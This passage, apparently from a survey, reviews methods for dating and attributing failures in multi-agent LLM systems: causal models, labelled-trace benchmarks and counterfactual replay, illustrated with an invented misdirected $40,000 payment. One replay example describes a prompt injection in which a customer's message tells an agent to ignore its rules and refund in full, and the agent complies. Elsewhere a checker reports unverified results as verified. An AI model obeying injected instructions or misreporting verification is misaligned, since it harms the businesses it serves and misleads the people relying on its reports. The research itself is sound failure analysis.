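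The reply is convincing when such evidence exists. But a trace may not show which of two answers the specialist relied on, and Nian and colleagues consider the wider problem of tracing who actually caused an outcome in a chain of agents largely unsolved. Even with the right variables, the degree of responsibility may be uncertain. For Chockler and Halpern, Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the investigator is allowed to imagine Billy's accurate throw missing, and 1/2 otherwise. A's answer would get 1 or 1/2 for the same reason.

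### The choice of variables

The results can depend on modelling choices that the facts don't settle. If a model has no variable for the decision to let the orchestrator pay unchecked, that decision cannot be a cause in it. Adding variables can also turn part of a cause into a cause by itself. Suppose the two-service model has separate variables for "only A was wrong", "only B was wrong" and "both were wrong". Holding the first two at 0 and correcting A's answer prevents the loss in the model, so A's answer alone becomes a cause under the 2015 definition. Halpern defends the same result for a forest fire with two sufficient causes, arguing that someone who adds such variables must care how the fire came about.

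Shapley shares are especially sensitive to how finely the investigator divides events. In the two-service case, the unchecked payment can be split back into two events, the specialist's missing check and the orchestrator's. Each missing check then gets 5/12 and each wrong answer gets 1/12. The missing checks' combined share rises from 2/3 to 5/6, although what happened on Monday is the same. The degrees of responsibility stay at 1 for each missing check and 1/2 for each wrong answer.

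Halpern accepts that no single model is uniquely right and considers this a strength, because it makes people argue openly about how to describe the case. That is a fair point, but the record service would probably want a variable for the company's lax permission, while the company would want one for the service's failure to verify changes, so they could agree on the definition and the trace and still get different answers.

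### Checks that nobody made

A causal model can represent a missing check as a variable with a particular value, but too many omissions then count as causes. Halpern imagines a patient who stays ill because his doctor forgot to treat him. If the model includes the hospital's 99 other doctors, their failure to treat him is also a cause.

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) concludes that equations alone are not enough to identify causes, and adds assumptions about what normally happens. The investigator then considers only alternatives at least as normal as what actually occurred. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and not other people's, so when a patient goes untreated, only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause. Halpern admits that this gives the modeller much freedom. He suggests limiting it by drawing on how often things happen, on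 moral rules and conventions, and on legal standards such as the required strength of a seat belt.

Those standards can conflict. The company in the payment case never required a check, so a check would have been abnormal by the standard of frequency. The missing check might then not count as a cause, and the company would benefit from having always been careless. But paying a changed account without a telephone call might be abnormal by the standard of ordinary business practice. Du and Chen avoid part of the problem by giving an omission a variable only when someone had a duty to act, but whether the missing check can count as a cause then depends on who wrote down the duties.

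### Why the models do not give a date

Halpern notes that a causal model can include time by giving each moment its own variable, and that this changes nothing essential in the analysis of the rock-throwing case. But the definitions identify causes, and each cause has its own time. In the original payment case, the wrong answer at 09:02, the unchecked handover at 09:03 and the unchecked order at 09:05 are all causes with the same degree of responsibility, so the definitions give no basis for choosing one of those times as the time of the incident.

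An investigator who wants one date has to add a convention for choosing among the causes. The earliest cause gives 09:02, or Friday if the model includes the false entry, and the last gives 09:05. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a version of the last-cause convention, the "point of commitment", which is the latest step at which deciding again still has a measurable effect on the outcome. The decisive step follows the earliest-cause convention, since it is the earliest step whose correction would have averted the outcome. With one record service, the decisive step is the wrong answer at 09:02. If a second service makes the same error, correcting either answer alone would not avert the outcome, so the decisive step becomes the specialist's unchecked handover at 09:03.

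People also do not clearly favour the last cause when they judge what produced a harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked people about an invented case in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version, participants thought the developer was better able to foresee the outcome than the user or the AI system, although the developer was among the parties furthest from it.

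Sometimes the investigator must date the harm before looking for its causes. Suppose the orchestrator would have sent the same payment on Tuesday if the 09:05 order had failed. The order passes the but-for test if the outcome is "the company lost $40,000 on Monday" and fails it if the outcome is "the company lost $40,000 that week".

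## Studies that label the faulty step in recorded runs

Causal models leave the investigator to choose among several causes. Since 2025, researchers have studied how experienced readers make that choice. They collect records of failed runs, ask annotators to mark the step where each run went wrong, and measure how often software picks the same step. The failures are wrong answers and broken code, so these studies provide evidence about task failure rather than harm.

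### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task and built the first collection for it, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. In 126 of the runs, which last at most ten steps, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for each question. The other 58 runs last up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which an orchestrator directs specialists that browse the web, read files and write code.

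The definition of a decisive error is counterfactual. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and let the later steps adjust to give a new run τ′. Then

Δ(t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and Δ(t) = 0 otherwise.

A mistake is decisive if Δ(t) = 1. Several mistakes in a run can be decisive, so Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest, t* = min {t : Δ(t) = 1}. In the payment case, a check by the specialist at 09:03 or by the orchestrator at 09:05 would have saved the $40,000, so the rule selects the specialist's missed check at 09:03.

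The definition is loose in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues have the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If everything after the correction goes right, fixing almost any mistake will rescue the run, so the earliest mistake will nearly always be decisive. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same collection but define the corrected run as one that simply unfolds from the repaired step. This test is stricter because the agents could make a new mistake after the repair.

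The annotators' guideline differs from both versions. They were to choose the agent first, allowing for some subjectivity, and then a step by that agent. If several agents had made mistakes, the annotators were to blame the one whose mistake was most serious. But the most serious mistake need not be the earliest. A reader who thinks sending $40,000 without a check is worse than reporting a number without one would blame the orchestrator and date the failure to 09:05.

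The guideline also required annotators to name an agent when none had made an obvious mistake. In the payment case, neither the record service nor the person who typed the wrong number is an agent in the chain, so annotators would have to name the specialist or the orchestrator.

Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the labels, which comes to nearly half an hour per run. They sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used, to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, so the collection gives one agent and one step even for runs on which they had disagreed.

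### How often software finds the labelled step

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of getting a language model to reproduce the labels. The model could read the whole trace at once, read it step by step until it noticed an error, or repeatedly choose the half of the trace more likely to contain the error. GPT-4o named the right agent most often when it read the whole trace (53.5%) and the right step most often when it read step by step (14.2%). Random guessing would have scored about 21% and 12%, so GPT-4o did much better than chance at naming the agent but only slightly better at naming the step. On the longest traces, accuracy on the step was close to zero.

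The agent and step scores can differ because one agent may act many times in a run, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. If software identified the specialist's call to the record service at 09:01 as the fault, but the labelled step was the specialist's handover at 09:03, it would have the right agent and the wrong time, and only the step score would reflect the error.

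Scores have since risen. In Liao and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the best accuracy in identifying the faulty step was 50.0% for the CaptainAgent runs and 32.8% for the longer Magentic-One runs. For the responsible agent, it was 68.8% and 74.1%, respectively. Their own method produced both step scores. It traces which steps used information from which earlier steps, selects up to four candidates, and uses a model to judge, without rerunning anything, whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and did not try the method with the strongest commercial models of 2026, so better scores may already be possible.

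The method includes fixed rules for dividing responsibility, for example between the agent that wrote a bad plan and the agent that carried it out. Some of the improvement may come from rules that match how the annotators tend to assign blame rather than from better causal reasoning.

Higher scores on other collections are not comparable. *BLADE* (2026) reports 57.6% for the step and 66.8% for the agent, averaged over five sets of runs that include both natural errors and errors planted by researchers. The location of a planted error is known, so there is much less room for disagreement. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.3% for the step and 81.0% for the agent on a collection called TracerTraj.

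Inaccurate methods can still be useful across many runs. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods, like the annotators, attributed failures most often to Magentic-One's web-browsing agent. That would help an engineer decide which agent to repair first, but not an insurer who needs to establish when a single loss occurred.

### The step at which failure becomes inevitable

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the faulty step is hard to find partly because the traces are incomplete. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. By their analysis, a developer could not reliably locate the fault from such a trace in at least 21% of its runs. Their own collection, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with the full input to every step. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, a model's accuracy in identifying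 the faulty step fell from 28% to 16%. In the payment case, a trace of outputs alone would not settle whether the old invoice was in the specialist's context at 09:02.

TraceElephant also uses a different definition. Chen and colleagues call a step decisive if it is the earliest at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min {t : every feasible continuation after step t fails}.

The step that Chen and colleagues label is closer to the point of no return than to the decisive step as Zhang and colleagues define it. Suppose an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a second agent, whose job is to catch such errors, approves it. Zhang and colleagues would label the invention as the decisive error, because correcting it would have rescued the run. Chen and colleagues would label the approval, because the run could still have recovered until then.

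The word "feasible" is hard to apply because an agent could in principle notice its mistake at any later step. Taken strictly, then, failure is hardly ever inevitable before the run ends. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by treating an error as recoverable while an agent whose role explicitly includes catching it has yet to act. This is sensible for repairing a system, but it makes the point at which failure becomes inevitable depend on who had a duty to check, as the date of an omission does.

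Early errors are harder for software to find than late ones. On TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, accuracy was 8% when the step labelled as faulty fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may cause no visible problem until a later step fails, whereas late errors tend to leave an obvious contradiction nearby.

### Three dates for one failure

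Instead of choosing one step, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, gave each failed run three dates. They studied 1,184 failed runs of programming agents that work by typing commands, covering seven models and three kinds of surrounding software. These were single agents, so the results concern the timing of failure and not how blame divides along a chain. The dates are:

- the decisive error, by which they mean the error that determined the failure, judged in hindsight and without a counterfactual test;
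- the point of no return, after which the agent never found its way back;
- the first visible sign of the error, if there was one.

In half of the runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, the point of no return had passed by about step 12, and a visible sign had appeared by about step 16. The median run lasted 27 steps. At step 2 of one run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder, but the command failed without any message. The agent assumed it had worked and began building a website in the wrong place. By step 6 it was fully committed to the wrong folder, but no error message appeared until step 23, when it tried to save the finished work to the project.

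The median run had only one step between the decisive error and the point of no return, even though the first two medians are five steps apart. About 39% of the runs had no gap, while 239 remained recoverable for more than ten steps. Whether a failure is dated to the error or to the point of no return therefore matters mainly in the runs with long gaps. The payment case resembles those runs, because the company could have recalled the money until 17:00.

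Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their point of no return is only empirical. They place it where they saw no later recovery, which doesn't show that recovery was impossible. An agent that could have recovered at step 20 but didn't would get the same label as one that couldn't have.

Hindsight also affects the first date. Among the 610 successful runs in the study, 71% contained at least one error that the agent then corrected, so a mistake at step 7 may look fatal only because the reader knows how the run ended. To test what was detectable at the time, Zhao and colleagues took 600 of the runs, half of which had failed, and gave a second model the opening parts of each without its outcome. The two versions of this monitor flagged only 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before the point of no return. Giving it the task's requirements raised the share of already lost runs that it identified from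 18.2% to 28.8%. These figures are for one model, but they are a reason to be cautious about blaming a supervisor who let a run continue past an error that is obvious in the finished trace.

### Errors that entered before the labelled step

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of each failure in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. They defined the origin as the earliest error whose consequences reached the final result. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, labelled the runs by reading each trace in full and filling in a form with 38 fields. No human labelled the same runs with the same form, so it is unknown how far a person would agree with Claude's labels.

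In the Who&When runs, the origin came a median of 18% of the way through the run. The origin matched the human label in 40 of the 88 runs and came earlier in 37, by a median of three steps. In those 37 runs, a plan or a list of supposed facts usually contained the false assumption already, and the human label marked the step that acted on it.

In the other 11 runs the origin came later than the human label. This is a more serious disagreement, because an origin should not come after the decisive step. Wang and colleagues checked these runs by hand and report that in most of them the labelled step was a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different error caused the failure. If they are right, correcting the labelled step would not have prevented those failures. The origin and the human label were within one step of each other in 66% of the short CaptainAgent runs but only 45%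 of the long Magentic-One runs. Agreement is most informative in the long runs, because some near matches will occur by chance in a run of ten steps.

The origins also show how common each candidate moment was. In ten runs the error was in the delegation, because the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the question. In 34 runs the error began while an agent was carrying out a step, and in 24 while it was planning. Claude attributed only one origin to an outside system, so failures that begin with a wrong record, as in the payment case, are nearly absent from this evidence. The runs involved sandboxed questions and programming tasks, and companies that rely on outside databases may see a different mix of origins.

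In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. An agent acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on, as when a checker noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming runs: for 58% of decisive errors, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid them.

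These findings make it easier to tell when some omissions occurred. If an agent ignores a contradiction in its own input, the omission occurs at an identifiable step. The specialist in the payment case, however, may never have seen anything wrong with the number.

### A crash that the labels assigned to agents

Wang and colleagues repeatedly found the same crash while reading the Magentic-One runs. The model provider's content filter rejected a routine request from the orchestrator to its language model, and the orchestrator stopped. The script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text search of all 184 Who&When traces found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and in none of the other traces. The count comes from matching text, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

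The script supplied the answer in 25 of the 26 runs. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator in 4 of these and another agent, usually the web browser, in the other 21. The last event before the failure involved two parties that the annotators had no way to name: the provider whose filter rejected the request and the people who wrote the script.

The 21 labels may still be right, since the browsing agent may have gone wrong long before the crash, and the run might have failed anyway. In Claude's own annotations, the crash is never the origin of a failure and is at most a second fault. But blaming the browsing agent means assuming that better browsing would have produced a correct answer despite the filter, or would have kept the orchestrator from sending the request that the filter rejected. Wang and colleagues conclude only that software can score well on these runs by blaming the browsing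 agent for the provider's error.

### Runs with several faulty steps

In 34 of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues also found a second, independent fault whose effects reached the failure. If either fault alone was enough to make the run fail, correcting only one would not have prevented the failure, just as correcting one of two wrong record services would not have saved the payment. No single mistake is then decisive under the stricter definition.

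One response is to leave such runs out. For *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) built RootSE, a collection of failed programming runs, and wanted to label the one earliest decisive step in each. Removing runs with unclear tasks or unfair tests left 364. They then kept only the 102 that failed exactly one test, because several failed tests might reflect several separate mistakes. This was a reasonable way to get clean labels, but it removed 72% of the 364 runs, so the success of single labels in RootSE is weak evidence of how often real failures have a single source.

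Other researchers label more than one step per run. Wang, Xie and Huo describe an earlier collection, TRAIL, in which annotators marked every erroneous step in 148 runs. Jiang and colleagues define the task to allow several faulty agents per run, each with its own faulty steps, but their score of 63.3% comes from a version with one faulty agent and one faulty step.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, give the clearest alternative definition. A step contributes to the failure if it meets two conditions:

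1. It was an error given the task and everything that had happened so far, meaning that the agent invented something, called a tool wrongly or failed to deal with a tool's error.
2. No later step corrected the error, and it contributed to the failure.

Yeh and colleagues drop the requirement that correcting the faulty step would make the run succeed, for two reasons. Long tasks often fail through several errors that build on each other. Annotators also cannot verify whether a correction would have worked, because they have neither a perfect replacement for the step nor a way to regenerate the rest of the run.

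This makes the labels reflect more accurately what a reader can know, but it loses the connection to the but-for test. A set of faulty steps has no single date, and it doesn't show which step mattered most. In the payment case the set might even be empty. The specialist invented nothing and called the right service, and the service reported no error. Passing on the number was arguably reasonable given what the specialist had seen.

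To find faulty steps, Yeh and colleagues trained a small program on 100 successful runs. The program learns how a language model's internal activity usually changes from step to step, and flags steps in a failed run that depart from this pattern. It needed no labelled failures and identified faulty steps better than methods that prompt a large model. But it can flag unusual steps that are correct and miss mistakes that follow the usual pattern. For example, a lookup that returns a false account number would probably look like any other lookup.

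### Agreement between annotators

The usual measures of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa, are 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| Source | Step marked | Annotators | Agreement or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Earliest decisive error | Three experts | 15–30% of labels uncertain |
| Chen and colleagues | Earliest inevitable failure | Three experts | Alpha 0.72 for the agent, 0.64 for the step |
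| Zhao and colleagues | Three dates | Two people, from a model's draft | Kappa 0.78–0.94 across the main labels |
| Wang, Xie and Huo | Earliest decisive error | Two people and an arbiter | Kappa 0.78 |
| Wang and colleagues | Origin | Claude | No human comparison |

Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that informed readers agree fairly well about a failed run, and somewhat better about who was at fault than about when the fault occurred. The higher figures from two other studies may overstate agreement. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft each set of labels before two people reviewed the run, so the reviewers may have agreed partly because they had read the same draft. Wang, Xie and Huo's annotators worked on runs chosen because a single error was likely, which may have made agreement easier. The figures also can't show which definition is best, because the annotators in each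 study followed one definition and might agree just as well on another.

Agreement among annotators is good evidence of where informed readers place the fault, which matters because an engineer, an insurer or a court will often have only a trace and somebody's reading of it. But annotators who agree may all be wrong about what would have happened if the step had been different. Chen and colleagues had reason to doubt such predictions, because they had found that many failures came from the system's design and that even a good correction might not save a long run. When they tested software that reran a system with a suspected step corrected, they therefore watched only the next three steps. Wang, Xie and Huo reran a sample of 30 programming runs with the labelled step corrected, and all 30 succeeded, but these were again runs with a single failed test.

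In the payment case, several readers might agree that at 09:03 the specialist should have compared the account number with the one on an old invoice. Whether that would have saved the $40,000 depends on which number the invoice showed, and the readers could all agree without having seen the invoice.

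## Experiments that rerun a chain from an earlier step

If the company could restore its agents to their state at 09:03, it could add a check, let them continue and see whether the check would have saved the $40,000. Researchers do this with failed runs in test environments, using a method called counterfactual replay. It puts the but-for test into practice by changing one step and letting the run continue from there. The runs are again task failures, such as unrepaired software or wrong refunds in a simulated shop, and none of them injured anyone.

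### How a replay works

To replay the specialist's handover in the payment case, an investigator would take four steps:

1. Restore everything to its state just before the handover, including the agents' contexts and the records they could look up.
2. Replace the handover with a report in which the specialist has compared the account number with an old invoice.
3. Let the same agents continue on their own, many times over, because a language model can respond differently to the same text.
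4. Count how often the supplier gets its money, and compare that with the count when the specialist makes its original report.

Restoring the state takes the most work. In *Repair or Resample*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restart the chain from the beginning. They check that each request to a model or tool matches the recorded one, then return the recorded result. The agents therefore reach the chosen step with the same history as before, and after that the models and tools respond live.

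### The control run

A better outcome after a change doesn't show that the change mattered, because the agents might have done better on a second attempt anyway. Luan and colleagues tested this on 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems that carry out tasks on the web. Even at the model's least random setting, the same failure came back only 68% of the time when they reran the whole task, and 81% of the time when they replayed the recorded run up to a chosen step.

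Nearly a third of the full reruns ended differently, but most of those presumably failed in some other way, because no method that reran the whole task repaired more than 6.9% of the failures in three attempts. A single targeted change during a replay repaired 20% of the failures.

The remedy is a control run, in which the agent's original action goes back in at the same step and the agent continues from there. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this into their score:

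repair score = success rate with the replacement action − success rate with the original action

Each rate comes from five continuations. Canale and Soulis chose failures from which the agent rarely recovered when they restarted it at its first irreversible action. When they replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this control, a useless diagnosis would have received credit for those successes.

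In the payment case, suppose the supplier gets its money in 90% of continuations after a checked report. Suppose it also gets its money in 35% of continuations after the original report, because the orchestrator sometimes phones suppliers before paying. The effect of the check is the difference, 55 percentage points.

### The chance of success after each step

Replay can also measure how much worse a run's prospects became at each step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restart an agent from many points in a failed run and record how often it succeeds from each. The prefix value V(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history after step t, with the number of steps it has left. The drop at a step and the step's share of responsibility are

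drop(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

share(t) = drop(t) / V(0)

where V(0) is the chance of success at the start. A failed run ends with a value of 0, so its drops add up to V(0) and its shares add up to one. A negative share means that the step improved the run's prospects.

These are invented values for the payment case, where success means that the supplier gets its money and the company doesn't lose any:

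| Moment | Chance of success afterwards | Drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.95 | | |
| 09:00 Delegation | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 09:02 Tool output | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 09:03 Specialist's report | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 09:05 Payment order | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 17:00 Settlement | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The largest drop is at the tool output at 09:02. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the "decisive step", although it need not be the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the outcome. The delegation has no share because the request was sound. The specialist's report has a small share because the specialist would seldom have checked the number anyway.

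Shen and colleagues place the point of no return at the first step after which they can be 95% confident that the chance of success is at most 15% and stays there. If the values in the table were exact, that would be the payment order at 09:05, since only a 10% chance remained that the bank would catch the mistake. An investigator who required a chance of zero would put it at 17:00, almost eight hours later.

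The shares also depend on how the agents usually behave, because each drop compares what happened at a step with what usually happens there. Suppose the specialist never looked at invoices and the orchestrator never phoned anyone. The chance of success would already be 0.10 after the tool output. The tool output's share would rise from 0.58 to 0.89, and the shares of the report and the payment order would fall to zero. An orchestrator that was always careless would therefore bear no responsibility, while one that was usually careful would bear a quarter of it for the same payment. This is acceptable for finding where this system's chance of success fell most, but it makes the shares a poor basis for dividing the $40,000.

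Prefix values follow the order in which the steps happened, so they suit a question about when harm occurred better than Shapley shares, which average over every possible order of events.

### Sudden and gradual losses in coding runs

Shen and colleagues measured these values on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software. An agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B attempted each of 150 tasks eight times. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. Shen and colleagues drew their failed runs from the 21 tasks with two to six successes, because a run that was bound to fail has no value to lose, and a run on a task the agent nearly always completes fails only by rare bad luck. They obtained values for 47 runs, using an average of 331 continuations per run.

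In 17 runs, the chance of success fell suddenly, with one step accounting for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, it fell gradually over several steps. The largest drop came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop.

One sudden drop in the success rate happened during a search that changed nothing on the computer. The agent was repairing a plotting library and had been reading the right part of the code. At step 6 it decided that the fault was elsewhere and searched for another file. The success rate fell from 9 of 32 continuations before the search to 0 of 32 after it. An investigator who looked only at actions that changed something on the computer would have missed this step.

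Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to read each run and mark the first mistake. In the run with the harmless search, three marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth marked step 49. Across the 47 runs, only 7 of the models' 162 labels fell on the step with the largest drop in the measured chance of success. Shen and colleagues directly tested 95 different labelled steps. The measured chance of success didn't drop at all at 64 of them, and it dropped by less than 0.2 at another 27.

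The result was similar for a weaker agent. Of its 60 failed runs, 20 were sudden losses and 40 were gradual ones. 63% of the tested labels showed no drop.

This is strong evidence that labels and drops measure different things, but weaker evidence that the labels are wrong. The models were told to identify the earliest error that contributed to the failure, and such an error may produce only a small drop if the agent would probably have made it later anyway. The same mismatch appears in the payment figures, where the earliest-error rule selects the specialist's missed check even though its share is only 0.05.

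The measurements are also fairly coarse. Most labelled steps had 16 continuations on each side, enough to detect a drop of 0.3 but not one of 0.05. In simulations based on the measured values, the full procedure correctly identified the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. This is a particular problem for gradual losses, where any of several small drops could be the largest.

Few of the labels came from people. One human annotator marked a subset of the runs, and 5 of the 10 labels tested showed no drop. Ten labels are too few to conclude much about the expert labels in collections such as Who&When.

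All these runs used a single agent without a network connection. They show that a failure can begin well before anything visibly goes wrong, but not how a loss divides among an orchestrator, a specialist and an outside service. The definition of prefix value would apply to a chain if "the agent" meant the whole system, but Shen and colleagues didn't try this.

### Failures that no single step made inevitable

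If a failed run had some chance of success at the start, that chance must have dropped most at some point, even if only slightly, but the run may have no step that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for such steps in their SILENT-Bench collection. Its agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and a run succeeds if the company's database ends in the right state.

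The replay applies the correct actions to a copy of the database after each change the agent made. Naagarajan and Streif define the decisive step as the first change after which those actions can no longer produce the right result. This is a strict kind of point of no return because it depends on what was still possible, not on what the agent would probably have done.

They found one in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. The share was 36.4% for airline customers and 2.3% for retail customers.

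Naagarajan and Streif call the failures with such a step harmful actions. They call the others omissions, in which the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal. For an omission, they label the point where the agent gave up, either the hand-off to a human or the last use of a tool. They acknowledge that this is a convention, and it nearly always puts the label at the end of the run.

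A rule that always picks the last step, without reading the run, matched 67% to 96% of the labels on three sets of runs where most failures were omissions. It did little better than chance on failures where a replay could confirm the step responsible. A high score on runs with mostly omissions may therefore show only that a method has learned where the labels tend to be.

Part of the difficulty is disagreement about what "decisive step" means. A language model asked to name that step tended to pick an early cause instead of the point where the agent gave up. On one set of airline runs, a model's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% when Naagarajan and Streif told it their convention for omissions.

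The payment case would have been an omission in this sense if the orchestrator had handed the job to a clerk who was on holiday. The supplier would have gone unpaid, although anyone at the company could still have paid it, and the last entry in the trace would show only the time the agent stopped. The actual payment was a harmful action, but 09:05 would still fail the strict test because the company could have recalled the money and paid the right account until 17:00.

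The specialist's failure to check is a different sort of omission, because the chain acted on the unchecked number instead of stopping at 09:03. SILENT-Bench is therefore little help in determining when that failure occurred.

### Repairs that work at different steps

ReplayRCA tests each diagnosis by its effect on a rerun, so it doesn't need a label for the right step to change. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they pay refunds, cancel orders and write to customers. For the diagnosis part of the study, Canale and Soulis selected 62 runs by agents that had failed the same task repeatedly. Thirteen language models each read every failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The original agent then continued the run from that action.

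Grok 4.7 had the highest repair score, at +51.3 points. The order of the models is uncertain, because no difference between any two of them was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model, and each of these five may have contained several independent mistakes.

Always choosing the last step worked much less well here. When Canale and Soulis required GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene there, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. But when models chose the last step freely, 90% of continuations succeeded, mostly because the agent had left out a single action at the end.

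In one 44-step run, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries, and the agent's email to him was missing or incomplete. The models disagreed about where to intervene:

| Step | Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
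| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |

The control run shows that the agent had a fair chance of recovering from step 42 without a change, so the change there did damage. The changes at steps 34 and 43 both helped, although they were nine steps apart. The higher score at step 43 doesn't mean the failure began with the email, since a later repair leaves the agent less time to make new mistakes.

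Canale and Soulis warn that a repair can work without addressing the earliest cause. In their example, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy fixes the outcome, and so does correcting the amount, so both repairs get full credit. In a replay of the payment case, a check at either 09:03 or 09:05 would likewise get credit, so the replay would not settle when the harm occurred.

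### Replaying a chain of agents

In a chain, a repair to one agent's message can make up for another agent's mistake. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, ran into this problem with Magentic-One, the orchestrator-led system behind the longer Who&When runs. Their method has four stages:

1. Divide a failed run into trials, each of which begins when the orchestrator makes a new plan.
2. Ask a language model which agent and step went wrong in each trial.
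3. Edit the orchestrator's plan or its instructions to a specialist.
4. Rerun the chain from that point.

The edits turned 18% of failed trials into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. With a different multi-agent system and a set of mathematics problems, they turned 49% into successes. The reruns confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suspected causes and left the rest undecided. Sometimes several different edits could fix the same run.

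Ma and colleagues edited only the orchestrator's messages, because improving a specialist's abilities would have meant rebuilding part of the system. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the orchestrator was at fault. In the payment case, adding "compare this with the last invoice" to the 09:00 request might well save the money, even though the original request contained no error.

They also reread 29 runs from Who&When and found the labels uncertain in 14. In 5 of these, both the orchestrator and a specialist had contributed to the failure. In one, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem. Editing either message might have made the run succeed, so a successful replay could not show that one agent alone was responsible.

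*Causal Agent Replay* divides the responsibility in such cases. Its basic experiment has the agent decide a step again, with nothing else changed, and measures how the outcomes shift. But the agent then also makes all its later decisions again, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter because the agent gets a second chance at the important one. The method therefore looks for the latest step with a measurable effect.

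In its example, a customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the rules and pay a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The decision is the latest step with an effect, and issuing the refund only carries it out.

*Causal Agent Replay* estimates Shapley shares by replay for failures that need two mistakes together. In a synthetic test with three steps, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. Those two steps received shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third received about 0. The shares add up to roughly 0.91, which is how much the two actual decisions raised the chance of a bad outcome. The method would suit the specialist's and the orchestrator's missed checks, but the published tests cover only small artificial models whose causal structure was known in advance.

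Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, use a simpler score for single agents. A step counts as responsible if at least one of three proposed replacements turns the failure into a success:

responsibility = 1 if any of the three replacements succeeds, and 0 otherwise

The score doesn't divide responsibility among the steps in a run, so several can each have a responsibility of 1. Luck can also raise the score. If an agent would recover in 20% of continuations regardless of the replacement, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 49% of the time.

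Bonagiri and colleagues used this method to repair 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). Only in the programming tasks, which account for 201 of these repairs, could a program execute the corrected run. For the other 354, in mathematics, question answering and medical browsing, a model predicted what would have happened. Those results are closer to the labelling studies than to replay, because nobody observed the corrected run.

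### What an investigator cannot restore

The biggest practical obstacle is that outside services cannot be reset to an earlier state. The company could restore its own agents to 09:01, but not the bank or the record service. If the record service has since corrected the supplier's entry, the same lookup will return a different number. Replaying recorded answers solves this only up to the changed step. After it, the specialist might look up when the supplier last changed its account, and the trace has no answer to replay because no agent made that lookup on Monday.

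Luan and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to cases where the investigator can reset, isolate or restore the outside state. *Causal Agent Replay* replaces real tools that have side effects with imitations. An investigator of the payment would probably have to do the same, because each of several hundred reruns could otherwise send another $40,000 to the wrong account. The results would depend on how well the imitation bank reproduced the real one, including how often the clerks notice a mismatch.

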